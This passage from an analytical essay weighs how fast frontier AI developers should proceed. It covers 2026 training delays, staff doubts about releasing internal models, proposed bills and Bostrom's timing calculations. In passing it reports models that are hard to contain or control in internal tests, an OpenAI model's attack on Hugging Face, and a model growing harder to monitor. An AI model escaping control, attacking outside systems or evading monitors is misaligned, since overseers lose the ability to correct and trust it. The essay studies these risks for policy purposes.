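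Anthropic could afford the delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion eleven days earlier in the largest stock market flotation on record. It also had a reputation to repair. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. Neither point makes the delay insincere, but a poorer company facing less criticism might not have done the same.

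### A company without products

Safe Superintelligence tried to avoid these pressures from the start. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in June 2024. They promised to build superintelligence and nothing else, so that no product schedule or short-term commercial pressure would interfere with safety. The company raised $1 billion within three months and later reached a valuation of $32 billion.

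Even so, the founders planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. They were still in a hurry without products to sell, perhaps because other companies were trying to build the same thing. Sutskever also became less sure of the original plan. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now thought it more important to release AI gradually, so that people could see what it does. By then the company had released no model and published almost nothing about its safety methods, so outsiders couldn't tell how careful it was. A company that releases a model commercially at least has to let other people test it.

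### What these cases can show

The waits show that developers can stop for weeks in a close race and survive, and that the time can be useful. In four weeks, OpenAI's agents found holes that its staff had missed.

Announced delays can't show how often developers wait when they should. Companies choose which delays to announce, and are most likely to publicise those that attract praise and good recruits. Nobody publishes a list of times when staff asked for a delay and executives refused. Mowshowitz says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

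The longest waits came in 2019 and 2022, when competition was weaker, while those in 2026 lasted between two weeks and about two months. Models have become far more dangerous since 2019, which ought to have made the waits longer. Race pressure would explain why they didn't lengthen, but so would income, because neither OpenAI in 2019 nor Anthropic in 2022 had much revenue to lose. Six cases chosen by the companies themselves aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

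None of the six waits led the developer to abandon a model because it couldn't make it safe.

### Staff who doubt the strongest models can be released

Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models much more powerful than their public ones, and the sources describe them as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

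The sources are anonymous, and alarmed people have more reason than others to call a journalist. But published evidence supports part of what they say. Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. 新智元 reports that an unreleased OpenAI model has reached a log-perplexity of 0.73, halfway from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.76 to the upper edge of the range where Pachocki expects new transformative abilities.

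OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to the delay in pretraining. The spokesperson added that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility also covers training and its own use of its models.

The reply matters because staff are also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. Doing so would stop customers from misusing them, but the company would still get faster research, and a possibly misaligned model would still be working on its own successors, with fewer outsiders able to see what it does. An unhurried developer that couldn't make a safety case for release would need a separate one for internal use, which would often fail for the same reasons.

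### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, thinks this group should not be deciding at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf writes that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He points out that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also compares evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

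Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February, which supports the complaint about revision. The charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself has held up less well. Karpf wrote in September, and in November Amodei asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for government powers to block the training or release of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their abilities. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to want the government to be able to stop its next model, unless it expected to pass the tests more easily than its rivals. Anthropic may expect that, which would be a good reason for someone else to write the tests.

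Karpf's criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI's proposal of 30 November. Altman and Brockman want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which they would raise as confidence in safety grows. They also want companies to show that their safeguards match each new level of capability. But they don't mention a role for government or explain how anyone would enforce the limit, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report on TechCrunch's coverage. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) sarcastically suggests that Altman could do something about the pace himself. This is slightly unfair, because Altman had stopped training two months earlier.

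### The bills before Congress

As of early December, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that would let the government overrule a company's decision by blocking dangerous models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws, according to a comparison by Transformer, an AI policy publication (*The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

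The three are Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

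When a regulator is slow or unsure, a developer can go ahead with a release if the regulator only has the power to block it. The MONITOR Act would make the developer wait for approval, as the Federal Aviation Administration does with a new airliner. Requiring approval before release wouldn't by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had no plans to release the model. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of preventing it.

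None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, enough time for OpenAI to release seven more frontier models at its recent pace. Asked in September about slowing AI development, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

### What keeps the decision inside the company

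Executives with a stake in the company make most of these decisions, and rivalry between developers doesn't explain why. A monopoly would probably keep the decision too, because handing it to someone else would mean giving up control and might lose it money. Anthropic could give its trust a vote on every risk report, not only on those that rely on marginal risk. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could propose the change now, and the board could approve it without other developers' agreement.

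The broken kill switch was an organisational failure, whereas weak safety cases are mostly a problem of immature science. Even an impartial judge would struggle to say whether a monitor that caught 99% of planted attacks would catch real ones. But such a judge could refuse to approve the model for that reason, which a company's own executives have seldom done.

Competition best explains why the waits are so short. Amodei compares a six-week wait with the gap between Anthropic and its rivals, and Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI lost ground by being cautious. Both companies want common rules so that careful developers don't fall behind, which suggests that they would wait longer if everyone had to. Trump gives much the same reason for not making them wait, though his concern is losing to China.

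## What waiting would cost

Developers have reasons to hurry besides fear of China or a rival company. If AI will cure diseases and make people richer, waiting postpones those benefits, with or without competition. Waiting could even make AI more dangerous. Current practice is therefore at fault for falling short of the unhurried process only if that process would be better.

### Benefits that arrive later

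Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died a few years before a cure for his disease arrived. Mowshowitz fairly complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential without arguing for it. But the objection to delay doesn't depend on Amodei's timetable. About 170,000 people die every day, and if better AI would prevent even a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about six million more deaths.

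Waiting may do less harm at first. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) doubts that AI just short of human level would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then take years to reach most patients. Medical researchers could also keep using the models they already have.

Societies have accepted delays like this before. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of these vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. Grace uses this to show that people often slow down valuable technologies, but it also shows how much harm excessive caution can do.

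Higher incomes are a weaker reason to hurry. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes people 10% richer with each year of use but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. If doubling people's income adds the same amount to their welfare however rich they already are, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years, which makes everyone 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster, as economists often assume, the best choice is to use it for 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. At a yearly risk of 2%, it is best not to use the AI at all under either assumption.

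Jones finds one major exception, so the case for haste depends mostly on medicine. Much larger risks can be worth taking if the AI also helps people live longer, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom, a philosopher and one of the authors of the race model, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. A patient who waits may get a better surgeon but may also die first. The basic calculation makes these assumptions:

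- Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average, so their yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ = 1/40.
- If superintelligence works, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years on average, so *m*₁ = 1/1,400.
- If it fails, everyone dies. The chance of failure is *p*₀ today, and safety work reduces it by the same percentage *g* every year. After *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).
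- Only people alive today count, and every year of life counts equally.

If the launch happens after *t* years, people can expect to live for another

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁ years.

The first part is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. The total is highest if the launch happens once the risk has fallen to

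(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

or immediately if the risk is already lower than that. The waits below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 69% |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
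| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Slow safety progress favours an early launch, because waiting barely reduces the risk while people go on dying. In the second row, the best choice is to launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone, which most people would find alarming.

Much of this result comes from the 1,400-year figure. In a simple choice between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth taking is 97%. It would drop to 33% if success added only 20 years to people's lives.

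The death rate also makes a big difference. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, while Bostrom's calculation uses 2.5%. His rate is an average over people's whole remaining lives, and most people alive today won't die for decades, so it overstates how many would die during a short wait. With 0.75%, the launch point in the second row falls from 19% to about 6%.

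The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue that leaving them out is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse overall. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, still finds the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should gain more than most people from an early launch, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

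In a later version of the calculation, safety improves fastest just after human-level AI first exists, because researchers can then study the real system. If such AI existed today with a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, slightly longer than the 14 months between models in the unhurried process. But in many cases it is also best to reach that point sooner, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This supports taking care in the final stage of development, but not slowing down the work that leads to it.

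### A break-even for one year

A simpler calculation shows how much a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to make up for the lives it costs. It assumes that:

- a year's delay postpones all of AI's medical benefits by a year;
- those benefits would prevent half of the world's 62 million deaths a year;
- a catastrophe would kill everyone, or 8.3 billion people;
- the life of everyone alive today counts equally, while future generations, money and quality of life don't count;
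- the delay has no other effect on how many people die.

The delay then causes 31 million deaths. Each percentage point of risk it removes saves 83 million lives on average, so it must reduce the risk by 31/83, or about 0.37 percentage points, to save as many lives as it loses. The table varies the second and third assumptions.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Reduction needed if a catastrophe kills everyone | If it kills one person in ten |
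|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.07 points | 0.75 points |
| 50% | 0.37 points | 3.7 points |
| 100% | 0.75 points | 7.5 points |

Much of the disagreement about delay is about how large the risk is to begin with. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to remove more than a third of the risk if the total is 1%, but only about a fiftieth if it is 20%. Greenblatt tentatively puts the risk of AI takeover at 45% with almost no extra time and 7% with ten extra years, an average reduction of 3.8 percentage points a year. That is ten times the break-even reduction if a takeover kills everyone, but only just above it if a takeover kills one person in ten.

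Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, since they lose little if the benefits start a year later but everything if humanity dies out. The break-even risk still doesn't fall to zero, because a war or an engineered pandemic could destroy humanity during the delay, and safe superintelligence might prevent that. For similar reasons, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

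### What only users can reveal

A model that does ten million tasks a day will run into situations that no tester thought of. People also learn to live with AI by using it. Bostrom warns that a pause could leave people facing much stronger AI without having adapted to weaker versions.

This is a good argument for releasing models, but not for replacing them every 75 days. The unhurried developer spends four months widening access to each model, and its staff can use what customers find to plan the next one. Faster releases give users more models to try, but the developer has less time to learn from each.

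A page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* disputes that releasing ever smarter AIs as fast as possible would teach people to build safe ones. Its reason is that nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want. The page may be right about superintelligence, but people can learn something from weaker AIs if they stop to investigate. OpenAI, for example, learned a lot about its training from the attack on Hugging Face.

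### Models worth studying

Safety researchers need models to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying alignment in that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The field's history partly supports him. Before OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on, so many worked on theory. MIRI, which led much of that work, later conceded that its main research programme had largely failed. In 2023, critics of a pause argued that stopping at GPT-4 would hold researchers back in the same way, by leaving them with models too weak to learn much from.

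However, a lot of safety work didn't depend on strong models. A company didn't need a deceptive AI to keep its agents' credentials separate, test a kill switch or work out how to give outside evaluators access. OpenAI and Anthropic were still doing such work in the autumn of 2026. A slower pace in 2023 could have given them time for it, although they might not have seen the need.

Amodei wants a slowdown now because today's models are worth studying, and developers have plenty to investigate, including why GPT-6 Astra became so much harder to monitor. But next year's model would be even more informative, and so would the one after it, so a developer could always use the same argument to put off stopping. Before a developer builds a stronger model for safety research, it should have to name a question that today's models can't help to answer.

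### Computing power in reserve

Suppose governments banned new frontier models for ten years while chipmakers kept improving their chips. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years, the same budget would buy 16 times as much when the ban ended. Developers might use it all at once, and better algorithms would make the jump in capabilities even larger. This computing overhang is a serious objection to a long pause that ends abruptly.

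The unhurried developer waits only 14 months between models. In that time, at the same rate, cheaper chips would give it about 1.4 times as much computing power. Algorithms and spending matter more, and at the normal rate in Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow 13-fold. The developer could still limit its next model to a fourfold increase and keep the rest in reserve. That reserve is dangerous mainly if the developer loses patience or someone else uses the same chips and algorithms first.

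Some people concluded that developers should advance as fast as possible so that no reserve builds up. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* argues convincingly that racing could itself create a sudden jump. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might find algorithms that let a thousand smarter AIs run on the same machines. The chips used to train a model can also run many copies of it once training ends. The same page accuses Altman of using the overhang argument in 2023 and then rushing to build far more hardware. That is a reason to doubt how seriously he took the argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

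### Who would lead during a pause

If a careful developer waits, a careless one or an authoritarian government may take the lead. One company may therefore be unable to follow the unhurried process alone, though this doesn't make the process itself worse.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, explains why the problem may be easier to solve than it looks. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival rushes, you have good reason to rush too. But if the rival waits, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

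Suppose also that going slowly together leads to a world halfway in value between one run by you and one run by your rival. Waiting is then better as long as you think a world run by your rival is worth at least a ninth of one run by you. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other. Carlsmith warns that the reasoning fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger, because that side would rush anyway. Carlsmith also fears that enforcing a worldwide slowdown could concentrate power.

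The AI Futures Project, which wrote the ten-year Plan A, thinks no country can avoid the problem by slowing down alone. The group believes that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). It would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If negotiations failed, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

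A government ban could drive work underground or into the military. Bostrom is more comfortable with a leading company using its lead to slow down, since this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But a lead of a few weeks would barely cover one stage of the unhurried calendar.

Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and a slowdown could help preserve its lead. But Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, which suggests that companies further behind may also think they would benefit.

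### Time that does some work

As many people die during an idle year as during a year of careful work. If waiting doesn't reduce the risk at all, *r* is zero in Bostrom's formula, and it is best to launch at once unless the risk is above 97%. Amodei likewise argues that the chance of disaster depends on what developers do, rather than being fixed. A developer should therefore decide before it waits what it wants to find out, who will do the work and what result would end the wait.

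Bostrom also considers what happens if people can run safety tests during the pause and act on the results. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and leave the risk slightly higher. The expected outcome improves in both, because people launch sooner when the tests go well and later when they don't. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

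The length of a delay can be a poor guide to how far it sets back AI abilities. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining will put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. If useful abilities also arrive three days late, the main break-even calculation favors the delay as long as it reduces risk by more than about 0.003 percentage points, or 1 in 33,000. Fixing 18,000 security issues could plausibly have reduced risk by that much. By contrast, Lifland expects that waiting 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research would delay the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months.

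A developer can also shorten the wait by doing the same work faster. The last column below is a rough guess at how long each stage of the unhurried calendar would take with many more people and computers.

| Stage | What more resources would speed up | What would still take time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the step | Reviewing the safety case | Fixing problems that nobody expected | 2 → 1 |
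| Train under supervision | Pretraining and checkpoint audits | Finding the cause of a fault before repeating part of a run | 4 → 3 |
| Test | Short trials and reading transcripts | Agent tasks that last a week, and trials with human participants | 3 → 3 |
| Look inside | Searching for planted flaws | Experiments that depend on the result of the last one | 2 → 1 |
| Outside review | Checking different parts of the safety case at once | Rounds of criticism, repair and retesting | 3 → 2 |
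| Decide and widen use | Investigating reports from users | Waiting for rare problems to appear | 4 → 4 |

The whole process would take 14 months instead of 18. The developer could start planning the next model after 10 months instead of 14, though 10 months is still about four times OpenAI's recent interval. With today's budget, the developer would have to take the extra people and computers from work on making models more capable, as Anthropic did when it moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects.

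AI systems could take over much of the work in the second column, and some of the research in the third. Even then, as Carlsmith points out, the amount of time they have matters. The final stage would be the hardest to shorten. A developer could collect experience faster by giving the model to more customers at once, but then more of them would be using it when the first serious problem appeared.
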